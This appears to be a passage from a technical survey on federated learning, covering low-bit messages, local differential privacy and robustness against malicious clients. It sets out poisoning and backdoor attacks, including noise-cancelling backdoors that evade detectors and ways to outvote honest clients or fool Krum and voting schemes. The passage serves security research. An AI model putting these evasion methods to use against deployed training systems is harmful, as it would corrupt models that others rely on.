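We measure error as the largest mistake in the estimated share of clients in any group of values. If a fraction α of clients are malicious and clients can send their values in full, the attack adds an error of about α. If each client can send only *b* bits, the attack adds about α√(*d*/2^*b*), up to logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of possible values. With 1,024 possible values and 1% attackers, the errors are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

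| Bits per message | Added error |
| --- | --- |
| 10 (enough for the full value) | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.23 |

The proof measures how many messages an attacker would have to change to make one population look like another. Shorter messages make different populations look more alike, so the attacker can change fewer of them. Acharya and colleagues also give a protocol that nearly reaches the limit. When each message is one bit, a public random function labels each of the 1,024 values 0 or 1, differently for each client. The client sends the label of its value, and the server counts the message toward every value with that label. One false message therefore counts falsely toward about 512 values.

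The randomness does not give a malicious client more influence over a single number, because the attacker's limit depends only on the range. For whole updates, the earlier comparison with norm clipping showed a similar loss.

### When differential privacy limits attackers

There is a good argument that privacy should make training more robust. If the final model is differentially private with respect to each client, then no client can have much effect on it, whether its data are honest or malicious. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) use this argument to derive guarantees that hold against any attack by a limited number of clients, in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*.

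In the user-level method, the server clips the norm of each update, adds up the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. A model with a privacy guarantee of ε for one client has a guarantee of *f*ε for a group of *f* clients, with a larger δ. Suppose ε = 0.5 and a model trained without attackers would misclassify an image with probability 5%. Ignoring δ, two attackers can raise this probability to at most 5% × e, or 14%, and four to at most 37%. With six attackers, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits them.

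The same reasoning can certify a prediction. If training would produce a model that picks the right class with probability *p*₁ and the runner-up with probability *p*₂, *f* attackers cannot reverse their order when *f* is less than ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2ε). With ε = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.05, the prediction is safe from two attackers. A smaller ε raises this number only if the model stays accurate. If ε falls to 0.1 but the extra noise leaves probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the guarantee covers one attacker.

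Xie and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on images and tweets. Moderately strong privacy increased the number of attackers that certified predictions could withstand, but very strong privacy reduced it, as did more heterogeneous data. A second guarantee, which limits how far attackers can reduce a chosen measure of loss, always improved with stronger privacy.

### Who adds the noise

These guarantees are consistent with the attacks on local privacy because they rely on a trusted server to add the noise. The server can clip whatever a client sends, then add noise that the client cannot influence. With local privacy, each client adds its own noise, so a malicious client can leave it out, and the guarantee covers only clients that follow the protocol.

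The next table compares the two arrangements for the example with 100 clients, an honest value of 0.001, B = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 for the coordinate. The trusted server adds Laplace noise to the average.

| | Trusted server adds noise | Each client adds noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest contribution by one attacker | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Attackers needed to cancel the average | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| Standard deviation of the noise in the average | 0.003 | 0.02 |

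A trusted server gives better accuracy and resistance to attack at the same ε, but it sees every client's update. Cheu and colleagues therefore recommend cryptographic methods that imitate a trusted server without exposing the messages. In the previous section, secure aggregation let each of 8,400 clients protect a million-coordinate update with values of about ±0.09 instead of ±8.4. This raises the share of attackers needed to cancel the honest average from 0.012% to about 1.1%. Attackers still have more influence than they would without privacy protection, because the clients still supply the noise.

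### The privacy-robustness-utility trilemma

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, ask how accurate any training method can be if it must tolerate *f* malicious clients and also protect each honest client's records from a curious server. Each of n clients holds *s* records, the model has *d* weights, and G measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error is at least

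*d*/(ε²n*s*²) + (*f*/n) · 1/(ε²*s*²) + (*f*/n) · G².

The first term comes from protecting privacy when there are no attackers, and the last comes from tolerating attackers when there is no privacy protection. The middle term is added only when a method has to do both, because local noise makes honest updates differ more, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from them.

Allouah and colleagues prove the bound for the simple task of estimating a mean, and it applies only when ε is small: at most about 0.007 with 100 clients and 1,000 records each. They also prove that their own algorithm nearly reaches the bound for smooth, strongly convex losses.

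The extra error can be small. The middle term is *f*/*d* times the first, so with ten attackers and a million weights it is 100,000 times smaller. Privacy then adds so much error that adding robustness barely increases the total. But this depends on how the server combines the updates. With the coordinate-wise median, the known upper bound for the middle term is *d* times larger, which makes it ten times the error from privacy in this example.

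Their aggregation rule avoids the extra factor by averaging the group of *n* − *f* updates that spreads out least in its most variable direction. Searching for this group directly is practical only with few clients or few attackers, since 100 clients and ten attackers already give about 17 trillion possible groups.

A trusted server changes this result too. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work showing that privacy and robustness help each other when only the published model has to be private.

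### Poisoning under local privacy

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested how effective poisoning attacks are in practice. They trained image classifiers with 20 clients, two of them malicious, under three privacy protocols. One protocol, LDP-FL, applies two-value rounding with the widened range to each model weight, and the other two add Gaussian noise during local training.

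The basic attack trains a local model to make as many mistakes as possible. The attackers can either put its weights through the randomiser or skip it and always send the value on the side they want. A stronger attack also estimates what honest clients will send and scales its own weights to counteract it. The table shows the percentage of test images that models trained with LDP-FL misclassified. Random guessing would misclassify 90%.

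| Images and model | No attack | Basic attack, randomised | Basic attack, not randomised | Stronger attack, randomised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small network | 11.3 | 64.1 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 18.9 | 48.3 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 32.9 | 71.9 | 88.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 53.5 | 51.9 | 86.0 |

When malicious clients skipped the randomiser, the basic attack did much more damage to the small networks, as the theory predicts, but not to ResNet-18. The stronger attack ruined all four models even with randomisation. LDP-FL probably makes this attack easier because it rounds whole weights, which gives an attacker more influence than rounding updates would.

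Stronger privacy made LDP-FL less accurate and easier to attack. Unstable training, rather than the attackers' wider range, may explain part of this. For example, training worked at ε = 0.674 but failed at 0.673, where the error rate was about 89%. The ε in LDP-FL applies to each weight separately, so the overall privacy was weaker than it appears from these values.

Robust aggregation helped in some cases. When the server used Multi-Krum, attackers needed 20–25% of the clients to seriously harm LDP-FL on the two easier datasets. On CIFAR-10, about 5% was enough with the small network and 10% with ResNet-18. These attackers could intercept the honest clients' messages and imitate the most common value on many coordinates. The server could not use trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values, because every LDP-FL client sends one of the same two values.

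### Hiding a backdoor in privacy noise

Privacy noise can also help attackers by hiding them. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in federated learning where each client adds Gaussian noise to its gradients. The server picked 30 of 120 clients in each round, and up to six of the 30 were malicious. Half of each malicious client's training data contained the backdoor.

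The researchers first compared attackers that added the required noise with attackers that left it out. The table shows results for handwritten digits with six malicious clients. "Success" is the percentage of images with the trigger that the model put in the attacker's chosen class, and "kept" is the percentage of malicious updates that got past the defence.

| Defence | Success without noise | Kept | Success with noise | Kept |
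| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | – | 96.6 | – |
| DeepSight | 10.7 | 4 | 95.6 | 100 |
| Flame | 11.4 | 2 | 69.3 | 37 |
| Krum | 100 | 98 | 77.5 | 36 |
| MESAS | 99.8 | 89 | 79.6 | 88 |
| FreqFed | 100 | 98 | 12.1 | 7 |
| FLShield | 91.9 | 45 | 82.2 | 37 |

DeepSight and Flame caught attackers that left out the noise but missed many that added it. The other defences failed even against the noiseless attack, and FreqFed did much better when the attackers added noise. Noise also weakened the backdoor. With only two malicious clients and no defence, adding noise cut its success rate from 89% to 41%.

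Li and colleagues then designed an attack, RING, that uses noise to hide malicious updates without weakening the attack. The malicious clients each draw random noise and subtract the group's average from it. If three clients draw 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, they add 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1, which sum to zero. Each update looks noisy, but the noise cancels out when the server adds the updates, and the backdoor remains.

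RING had an average success rate of 90.3% across four image and text datasets and the same six defences. On the digits, two malicious clients among 30 were enough for over 80% success against every defence except MESAS. MESAS limited the attack's success rate to 4%, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell to 53%. Li and colleagues also tried several countermeasures, but each substantially reduced accuracy or privacy.

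These experiments used no quantisation, but attackers could probably coordinate random rounding in the same way. Suppose six attackers want to send an average of B/3. They can randomly choose four of themselves to send +B and have the other two send −B. Each attacker then sends +B with probability two thirds, just as an honest client holding B/3 would, but the average of their six messages is exactly B/3, with no rounding error.

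The RING results do not undermine the certificates of Xie and colleagues, which rely on noise added by the server and protect against changes to a client's whole contribution. In the RING experiments, the clients added the noise, and the privacy guarantee covered single training records.

### Shrinking the range for sparse updates

Better protocols can reduce the attackers' advantage but not remove it. Zhao and colleagues propose one for sparse vectors, where only *k* of each client's *d* coordinates are non-zero. Clients in federated learning produce such vectors when they send only a few coordinates to save bandwidth.

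The server gives each client a random list of +1s and −1s. The client multiplies its vector by this list, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. It then clips the sum, randomises it and sends it. If the vector has 100 non-zero coordinates, each +1 or −1, the sum could be anywhere from −100 to 100, but it is typically about 10 in magnitude. Clipping it to ±10 therefore cuts the largest message an attacker can send by a factor of ten.

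Clipping normally adds bias, but the server can correct it when every non-zero value is +1 or −1. The sum then has the same distribution as the total of *k* coin flips, whatever the client's data are, so the server can calculate exactly how much clipping shrinks the average and reverse the shrinkage. Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to values between −1 and 1.

Zhao and colleagues prove that *f* attackers can add a total error, summed over coordinates, of at most about *f*√(*dk* ln *n*)/(*n*ε), whatever messages the attackers send. The best earlier method has a bound of about *k*(*d*√*f* + *f*√*d*)/(*n*ε). With a million clients (*n*), 1,000 attackers (*f*), 10,000 coordinates (*d*) and 100 non-zero values (*k*), the new bound is about 11 times smaller, ignoring constants. Under the strongest attack they could design for each method, the error of their own method grew much more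 slowly as the number of attackers increased. Without attackers, their method was at least as accurate as existing methods.

The bound still contains 1/ε, as the theorem of Cheu and colleagues requires, so stronger privacy (a smaller ε) still gives each attacker more influence. The bound also covers only a single average rather than repeated rounds of training.

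## Which schemes claim both protections, and what have they shown?

Several schemes use the same low-bit messages to protect both clients' data from a curious server and the model from malicious clients. They differ mainly in how they add the randomness that privacy requires. Most of their tests are weak evidence of robustness, because the attackers in them follow the protocol more closely than a real attacker would have to.

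### Adding noise to signs

*Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia, 2020) starts with SignFed, a scheme that has no privacy guarantee. In each round, the server picks 100 of 1,000 clients. Each client trains for several steps and sends the sign of every coordinate of its update. The server takes a majority vote and moves each weight by a fixed amount, about 0.001. Every client gets one vote regardless of how much data it reports, because a malicious client could lie about the amount. On four datasets, SignFed was one to three percentage points less accurate than full-precision averaging.

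The SignFed experiments included two attacks on overall accuracy. In one, malicious clients send random updates. In the other, they pool their data, train the model to make more errors and all send the same resulting update. The table shows SignFed's accuracy in percent on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on film reviews (IMDB), where guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | Malicious clients | MNIST | IMDB |
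| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random updates | 20% | 98 | 86 |
| Random updates | 40% | 94 | 54 |
| Training for errors | 20% | 98 | 72 |
| Training for errors | 40% | 79 | 52 |

Full-precision averaging failed under both attacks with 10% malicious clients, because they could send very large updates.

Kerkouche and colleagues also prove that SignFed converges under the random attack, with a noise term proportional to 1/(1 − α) when a share α of clients is malicious. This term grows more slowly than the 1/(1 − 2α) in Bernstein and colleagues' bound for inverted signs, because random votes tend to cancel. When 60% of clients are malicious, the term is only 2.5 times as large as with none, yet the model did not learn in the tests. The theorem assumes one local step and very large batches, whereas clients in the MNIST tests took 30 steps on batches of ten.

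Sending only the signs of updates also seemed to help privacy. An attack that tried to infer whether a client's face photographs included a group of black people was right 92% of the time with full updates and 50% with signs. The researchers did not treat this as a guarantee, and two years later the ROG attack recovered recognisable images from signs.

A second version, DP-SignFed, adds a guarantee of differential privacy for a client's whole dataset. Each client adds random integers drawn from a discrete Gaussian distribution to the signs of its update. It then encrypts the result so that the server can read only the sum across clients, which lets each client add only a small share of the total noise.

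The total noise is still large. One client's signs form a vector of norm √*d*, about 1,290 for the digit recogniser in the earlier examples, and the noise must hide all of it. With a noise multiplier of 1, the sum of 100 signs receives noise with a standard deviation of 1,290. Even if all 100 clients agree on a sign, the server recovers it only 53% of the time, but this small edge over chance adds up over 200 rounds. DP-SignFed reached 87% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1 and 91% at ε = 4.

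But the noise also increases the message size to 21 or 22 bits per coordinate, and the encryption stops the server from checking the messages. In the tests, malicious clients left out the noise and multiplied their signs by 5,000. In the example above, one such client outweighs the noise and 99 honest clients that oppose it more than 99.9% of the time.

The next table compares the two versions. DP-SignFed gave nearly the same results at ε = 1, 2 and 4.

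| Test | Malicious clients | SignFed | DP-SignFed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the digit 5, which attackers mislabel | 10% | 97% | 0% |
| Images of 0 that the model labels 1, as attackers want | 2% | 0% | 98–99% |
| The same | 10% | 97% | 98–99% |
| T-shirts that the model labels trousers, as attackers want | 10% | 0% | 78% |

Only the attackers had examples of the 0s and the T-shirts, so honest clients could not correct the error. This backdoor worked on MNIST when 10% of clients were attackers, even without privacy noise. Under the two attacks on overall accuracy, DP-SignFed failed to converge when just 1% of clients were malicious.

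Kerkouche and colleagues suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between differential privacy and robustness. Their experiment does not isolate this trade-off, because it also removes the limit on message size. If attackers could send only −1 or +1 before noise was added, each would have no more influence than one honest client, as in SignFed. The experiment does show that this way of adding privacy removes the protection the one-bit format gave.

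### Building the noise into the rounding

β-StoSign, the scheme of Xiang and Su, keeps the noise inside a one-bit message, so a malicious client cannot multiply its vote. A round works as follows:

1. Each selected client computes its average gradient on a small batch and clips every coordinate to [−B, B].
2. It applies the widened two-value rounding described earlier, with range B + β, and sends the resulting signs.
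3. The server discards anything other than −1 or +1 and takes a majority vote, which updates the model as in signSGD.

The convergence theorem holds even if attackers send arbitrary signs and know which clients the server has picked. The attackers can also change from round to round, so every client could be malicious at some point during training. The theorem allows heterogeneous data but requires every client's true gradient to lie within the clipping range.

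Suppose M clients take part and τ of them are malicious. The theorem guarantees that the vote on a coordinate is more likely right than wrong once the average gradient there exceeds

noise + 2(B + β) · τ/M.

The noise term comes from rounding and random batches, and shrinks as 1/√M. A further term, for gradients that fall outside the range because the batch is small, becomes negligible as batches grow. The attack term depends on the attackers' share, so adding clients does not reduce it if the share stays the same.

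With B = 0.01, β = 0 and 10,000 clients, the noise term is at least 0.00024. A hundred attackers add about as much, 0.0002. This is why Xiang and Su describe the tolerance as of order √M, where M is the number of clients. With up to about √M attackers, the average gradient still falls as 1/√T + 1/√M over T rounds. The tolerated share of attackers shrinks as the number of clients grows, from 1% of 10,000 to 0.1% of a million. Additional attackers enlarge the region around a critical point where training may stall, rather than making it fail at once. With 10% attackers, training may stop making progress on gradient coordinates smaller than about 0.002.

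The theorem bounds the sum of the absolute gradients over all coordinates, so its attack term also grows with the number of weights *d*. The noise term should too. The proof multiplies it by 2*d*, but the printed theorem omits this factor, which makes the bound look far better for large models than it is.

The earlier example, with B = 0.01 and β = 20,000, gave strong privacy, with a total ε of 1 across a million coordinates. By the same theorem, one attacker among a million clients adds 0.04 to the threshold in this setting. Both guarantees are correct, but the robustness guarantee is vacuous here because no true gradient can exceed 0.01.

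Xiang and Su tested β-StoSign on heterogeneous MNIST data with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers flipped labels, sent a reversed and scaled-down copy of the honest clients' average gradient, or shifted their gradients slightly away from that average (an attack called "A Little Is Enough"). β-StoSign reached a lower training loss than Krum, the geometric median and centred clipping, three robust aggregation rules that used full-precision gradients, both without privacy (β = 0) and with weak privacy (β = B).

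These attackers altered their gradients and then passed them through the honest rounding step, which made the attack much weaker than it could have been. For example, if the honest value is 0.001 and B = 0.01, each malicious client in the second attack aims for −0.0001, a tenth of the honest value with the sign reversed. After honest rounding, 20 such clients lower the expected average from 0.001 to 0.00078. If they skipped the rounding and always sent −0.01, the average would be −0.0012, and the vote would usually go the wrong way. The theorem covers this stronger attack, but the experiment did not test it.

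### Letting clients leave votes blank

Jin, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *TernaryVote*, reduced the privacy cost of β-StoSign by allowing a third value, zero, and by using Gaussian differential privacy to add up the cost. Each client clips the gradient of every training example to [−c, c], averages over a batch and turns each coordinate x into

- +1 with probability (A + x)/(2B),
- −1 with probability (A − x)/(2B),
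- 0 with probability 1 − A/B.

The mean of the message is x/B, so B sets the range, as B + β does in β-StoSign. The parameter A controls how often a client sends a nonzero vote. If A = B, clients never send zeros, and the scheme is two-value rounding again. The server adds up the votes on each coordinate and uses the sign of the total, or zero if the votes tie. A variant, TernaryMean, uses the average instead.

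For a batch of *b* examples, the privacy parameter for one example in one round is approximately

μ = 2c√*d* / (*b*√((A − c)B)).

It therefore grows with √*d* instead of *d*, and larger batches improve privacy because each example matters less. For example, with a million weights, batches of 128, c = 0.0003 and clients voting on 1% of coordinates, μ = 0.1 requires A to be about 0.0048 and B about 0.48, which makes the range 1,600 times the clipping limit.

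Jin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed B, the average gradient falls as 1/√T + B/√M over T rounds with M honest clients, the same form as for β-StoSign. A large B makes the second term large, so they give another theorem for strong privacy, in which B grows with √T. Its bound is of order 1/μ + μ/√T, where μ is now the total over all rounds, and matches that of ordinary private training with Gaussian noise. The 1/μ term does not shrink with more rounds, so a fixed privacy budget leaves a permanent error.

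The table compares the percentage accuracy of TernaryVote with that of Gaussian noise plus random deletion of coordinates, at the same μ and the same share of non-zero coordinates. The CIFAR-10 rows come from one of two settings tested.

| Dataset and method | μ = 0.1 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian noise | 32.8 | 71.6 | 74.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, TernaryVote | 61.4 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
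| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 13.0 | 30.8 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TernaryVote | 23.2 | 36.1 | 37.7 |

TernaryVote did better than the Gaussian method throughout, with the largest gap where privacy was strictest. Part of the gap may come from clipping, since the Gaussian method limited the norm of each gradient and TernaryVote limited each coordinate. On CIFAR-10, both methods were still far less accurate than ordinary training. TernaryVote also uses one bit instead of 32 for each non-zero value.

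The μ in this table covers a single round. In the Fashion-MNIST test, the server picked 50 of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds, so a typical client took part 100 times, and its total μ is √100 = 10 times the value shown. At μ = 0.1, an observer who starts with even odds can guess whether a given example was in the data with at most 52% accuracy. Over all rounds, that μ grows to 1 and the limit rises to 69%. A per-round μ of 1 grows to 10, where the limit is practically 100%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that μ is per round and note that they have not counted the extra privacy from random batches.

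They also ran the ROG attack against clients training the small network LeNet on batches of 32 ImageNet photographs, with μ = 1. They scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, so a higher score means better protection. The scores were 0.446 with TernaryVote and 0.365 with Gaussian noise. This is evidence of better protection against one attack on a single round's message, but it does not show how well an attack would do if it were trained on ternary messages or combined several rounds.

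### What a TernaryVote attacker could send instead

The robustness claims for TernaryVote depend on an assumption about how attackers make their messages. Jin and colleagues reason that the server would easily spot a client that sent anything other than −1, 0 or +1. They assume that an attacker picks any gradient between −c and c and passes it through the ternary compressor. But a client can send a valid list of −1s, 0s and +1s without using the compressor.

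Under their assumption, the general theorem tolerates on the order of √M attackers, much as β-StoSign does. Another theorem guarantees progress as long as the attackers' gradients on a coordinate do not outweigh the honest ones. If every attacker sends the true gradient with its sign reversed, M honest clients can therefore withstand M − 1 attackers, just under half of all clients.

The next table shows how much this depends on the attack. It uses the values from the example above (A = 0.0048, B = 0.48 and c = 0.0003) and an honest gradient of 0.00003, which is a tenth of the clipping limit.

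| What each attacker does | Honest clients it cancels | Share of attackers that ties the expected vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compresses the reversed true gradient | 1 | 50% |
| Compresses −c | 10 | 9.1% |
| Votes −1 on a random 1% of coordinates | 160 | 0.6% |
| Votes −1 on every coordinate | 16,000 | 0.006% |

The theorems cover only the first two rows. In the last row, the attacker benefits because honest clients leave 99% of their votes blank. If 100 honest clients each vote on 1% of coordinates, together they cast an average of one vote per coordinate, the same as a single attacker that votes on every coordinate. When honest votes are almost evenly split, as they are under strong privacy, that attacker decides about 73% of coordinates, ties on about 21%, and loses on only 6%.

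The server could easily detect this attack by counting the non-zero values in each message. With a million coordinates, an honest message has about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100, while the attacker's has a million. If the server rejects messages with too many, it limits the attacker to the third row of the table.

But an attacker can still cast its 10,000 votes on the same 10,000 coordinates in every round and win most of them against 100 honest clients. This would suit a backdoor that needs to change only 1% of the weights. Each message would have a normal number of non-zero values, but a server that compared messages over several rounds would notice the repetition.

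Jin and colleagues tested attacks on Fashion-MNIST with μ = 0.5, 100 honest clients and up to 20 attackers. The attackers reversed their own gradients, reversed the honest average or used the "A Little Is Enough" attack. TernaryVote was more accurate than Gaussian noise combined with Multi-Krum or centred clipping. The attackers set A = c in the compressor because they didn't need privacy. This removes noise from their messages but also makes them vote less often than honest clients, whose A must be larger than c.

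Each honest client voted on only 0.1% of coordinates in this test. With fifty honest clients, about 95% of coordinates would receive no honest vote each round, so a single attacker that voted on every coordinate would decide those alone. The experiment shows that TernaryVote resists clients with bad gradients, but gives no evidence that it resists clients that write their own messages.

### Voting for levels with random codes

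*Compressed Private Aggregation for Scalable and Robust Federated Learning over Massive Networks* (Lang, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the server estimates how common each value is among clients without decoding any single update. In the simplest version, the client rounds a coordinate to one of several levels. The client and the server share a random list with one entry per level, half of them +1 and half −1. The client looks up the entry for its level, applies randomised response to it and sends the resulting bit.

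Suppose there are four levels and three clients all hold the third. Their lists are (+1, −1, +1, −1), (−1, −1, +1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1, −1). The third entry in each list is +1, so without randomised response each client sends +1. The server multiplies each list by the client's bit and adds the results, which gives +3 for the third level and −1 for each of the others. The server corrects such totals for randomised response to estimate a histogram of the levels, then updates the model using the levels weighted by this histogram.

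The scheme can also encode several coordinates together in one bit. A two-bit version that uses a coarse and a fine set of levels is more accurate with few clients. It raised a simple digit recogniser's accuracy from 49% to 59% with ten clients, but only from 85% to 86% with 1,000. Lang and colleagues note that each extra bit also gives a malicious client more influence.

They claim two kinds of privacy. The first is k-anonymity, which here means that at least k levels would have produced the same bit before randomised response. Half of the levels share each bit, so eight levels give k = 4. Most of the tests use two levels, which gives k = 1 and therefore no anonymity.

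The second is local differential privacy with parameter ε in each round. The proof covers one bit, but a client sends a bit for every coordinate or small group of coordinates. The simple digit recogniser has 7,850 weights, so with one bit per weight and ε = 0.5 per bit, adding the bits' ε values gives a total of 3,925 per round. More careful accounting would lower this total, but not to a useful level for two clients whose bits all differ.

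The convergence theorem allows heterogeneous data and any number of local steps. For strongly convex losses, the error falls as 1/T, the same rate as without compression or privacy, if the spacing between levels shrinks with the step size. Randomised response at ε = 0.5 multiplies the bound on the squared error of the estimated histogram by about 17, and this bound is inversely proportional to the number of clients. The theorem assumes that all clients are honest. The support for robustness is an experiment and the argument that a malicious client can at most flip its bits.

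In the experiment, 20% or 30% of the 1,000 clients were malicious and either always sent 1 or flipped their bits at random. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 30% case.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Always 1 | Random flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, linear | 85 | 84 | 84 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 86 | 84 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 50 | 47 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional layers | 67 | 69 | 66 |

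These attacks are mild because they remove some of the honest signal and add noise without steering the model. The server multiplies each bit by a random list, so a client that always sends 1 contributes the list itself, which pushes the model in a random direction. Random flips cancel out on average.

A client knows its own list, so it can work out which bit pushes a coordinate the way it wants and send that bit every time. At ε = 0.5, the server multiplies every bit by about 4.1 to correct for randomised response. With two levels, a malicious client that skips the randomisation therefore counts for about four honest clients that all agree. If such attackers made up 20% of clients, the smaller of the two shares in the experiment, they would cancel the honest average even where every honest client had the same sign.

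### Using one-bit codes only as a check

Two papers from 2025 also try to protect against both poisoning and inference. *LSHFed*, by Cheng, Yang and colleagues, uses one-bit codes to screen updates, but clients still send full-precision gradients. *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* addresses a setting where clients learn personalised models.

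In LSHFed, clients work in groups, each with its own aggregator. Each client adds a random mask to its gradient, and the masks in a group sum to a known total, which the aggregator subtracts. The aggregator then reduces the group's gradient to a short code by splitting it into columns, multiplying each column by several fixed vectors and keeping only the signs of the results. For example, the column (3, −1) and the vector (1, 2) give 3 − 2 = 1, so the bit is 1. A trusted verifier compares each group's code with the code it accepted in the previous round and uses the groups whose codes differ least from it.

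The codes can be as small as 0.07% of the gradient, so checking them takes few resources. But they do not record the gradient's magnitude. If a client multiplies its gradient by 1,000, every bit of its code stays the same, so the code alone cannot reveal the scaling attacks that a fixed range would rule out. If the verifier accepts an attack, that attack also becomes the standard for the next round.

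Cheng and colleagues argue that the scheme resists any share of attackers below one half, if malicious codes are clearly farther from the previous code than honest ones are. They report high accuracy when up to 50% of clients are malicious and flip labels or alter gradients. But the verifier can reject only whole groups. If half of the clients are malicious and groups of five are chosen at random, 97% of groups would contain an attacker. The scheme therefore depends on reputation scores, which make clients with suspicious results less likely to take part again.

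The privacy argument relies on the masks and gives no ε. The clients generate their masks in a chain, each passing on what remains of the total. A client's two neighbours can work out its mask by subtracting the remainder it passed on from the one it received. If they also obtained the masked gradient from the aggregator, they could recover the original. Cheng and colleagues assume that aggregators are curious but do not collude, so this attack lies outside their threat model.

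### Guarantees and tests compared

In the table, "proved robustness" means a convergence theorem that allows malicious clients. The last two columns describe the tests with attackers.

| Scheme | Privacy guarantee | Proved robustness | Attackers tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SignFed | none | random updates only | up to 60%, sending random updates or training for errors | 79% accuracy on MNIST with 40% training for errors |
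| DP-SignFed | ε = 1 to 4 for a client's whole dataset over 200 rounds, if the server sees only the sum | none | 1–40%, leaving out noise and multiplying signs by 5,000 | no convergence with 1% |
| β-StoSign | ε per coordinate and round; 1.1 in the attack test with privacy | any signs; the error grows with (B + β) times the attackers' share | 20 of 100, altering gradients but rounding honestly | lower training loss than three robust rules |
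| TernaryVote | μ per round for one training example | only attackers that use the ternary compressor | up to 20 alongside 100 honest clients, using the compressor | higher accuracy than two robust rules with Gaussian noise |
| Compressed private aggregation | ε = 0.5 per bit and round | none | 20–30% of 1,000, sending constant or randomly flipped bits | accuracy at most 3 points lower |
| LSHFed | masks, with no ε | informal argument for less than half malicious | up to 50%, flipping labels or altering gradients | high accuracy reported |

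## What do robust aggregation, secure aggregation and input checks add?

A server that sees individual messages can try to discount the malicious ones. If it sees only the sum, each client's message is better hidden, but the server needs another way to check that every message follows the format.

### Medians and trimmed means

Robust aggregation rules work well when a malicious value such as −12 stands out from the honest ones, but after two-value rounding, no single value does. The median is whichever value more clients sent, so it is the same as a majority vote. The trimmed mean drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest values and averages the rest. With only two possible values, it usually drops *k* of each, which makes the average slightly larger in magnitude but can't change its sign.

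The table shows results for 100 clients, with an honest value of 0.001 and B = 0.01. It uses the expected number of clients that send each value. The attackers always send −0.01, and the trimmed mean drops ten values at each end.

| Rule | Two values, no attack | Two values, ten attackers | Three values, no attack | Three values, ten attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.001 | −0.0001 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |
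| Trimmed mean | 0.00125 | −0.000125 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

When updates are limited to three values, honest clients send zero 90% of the time. The median and the trimmed mean then stop training as well as the attack. Under TernaryVote, where clients may vote on only 1% of coordinates, the median is almost always zero.

### Comparing whole updates

Other rules measure the distance between updates. For two-value messages, the squared distance is 4B² times the number of coordinates where they differ. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, an attacker that always sends −0.01 stands out because it differs from an honest client on 55% of the coordinates, while two honest clients differ on 49.5%.

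Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, can still choose an attacker's update. With 100 clients and an allowance for ten attackers, it adds up each update's squared distances to its 88 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. An honest update differs from its neighbours on 49.5% of coordinates. If ten attackers send identical messages, each of their updates has nine neighbours at distance zero and 79 that differ on 55% of coordinates. The average is 49.4%, so Krum picks an attacker. The server could reject exact copies, but eleven attackers could each flip a random 1% of their values and one would still be chosen. Even when Krum picks an honest client, it uses a single rounded message, which has the wrong sign on 45% of coordinates.

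Heterogeneous data make distances less informative. Suppose half the honest clients have +0.005 on every coordinate and the other half have −0.003, so the average is still 0.001.

| Pair of clients | Coordinates on which they differ |
| --- | --- |
| Two that hold +0.005 | 37.5% |
| Two that hold −0.003 | 45.5% |
| One of each | 57.5% |
| Attacker and a client that holds +0.005 | 75% |
| Attacker and a client that holds −0.003 | 35% |

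The attacker is closer to the clients that hold −0.003 than those clients are to one another, so it looks like a typical member of their group. Even when honest clients have similar data, an attacker can pass a one-round comparison by opposing them on only a few coordinates, as in the earlier example.

### Rounding noise and robust rules

Attackers can hide within the disagreement among honest clients, and random rounding adds to it because clients with the same update send different messages.

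Zhu and Ling (2021), in *BROADCAST*, calculated this effect for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. Suppose the expected squared error of rounding is at most *q* times the squared norm of the update, as in QSGD. If a share α of clients is malicious, the squared error of the geometric median is at most

2C² · (batch noise + disagreement between clients + *q* · mean squared norm),

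where C = (2 − 2α)/(1 − 2α), plus a small term if the server computes the median inexactly. The factor 2C² is about 14 with 20% attackers and 72 with 40%. The number of clients does not appear, so the bound does not improve when more clients take part, as it would for an average of honest messages. In their convergence theorems, rounding affects only the step size when everyone is honest, but under attack it adds to the final error.

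BROADCAST reduces rounding error by having the client and the server keep the same running estimate of the client's gradient. The client rounds and sends only the difference between its gradient and the estimate, and both sides add a fraction of this message to the estimate. If the gradient stays at 0.008 and the fraction is a tenth, the difference averages about 0.001 after 20 rounds, and the rounding error shrinks with it. BROADCAST also reduces batch noise by storing the latest gradient for each training example and using the stored gradients to correct new ones.

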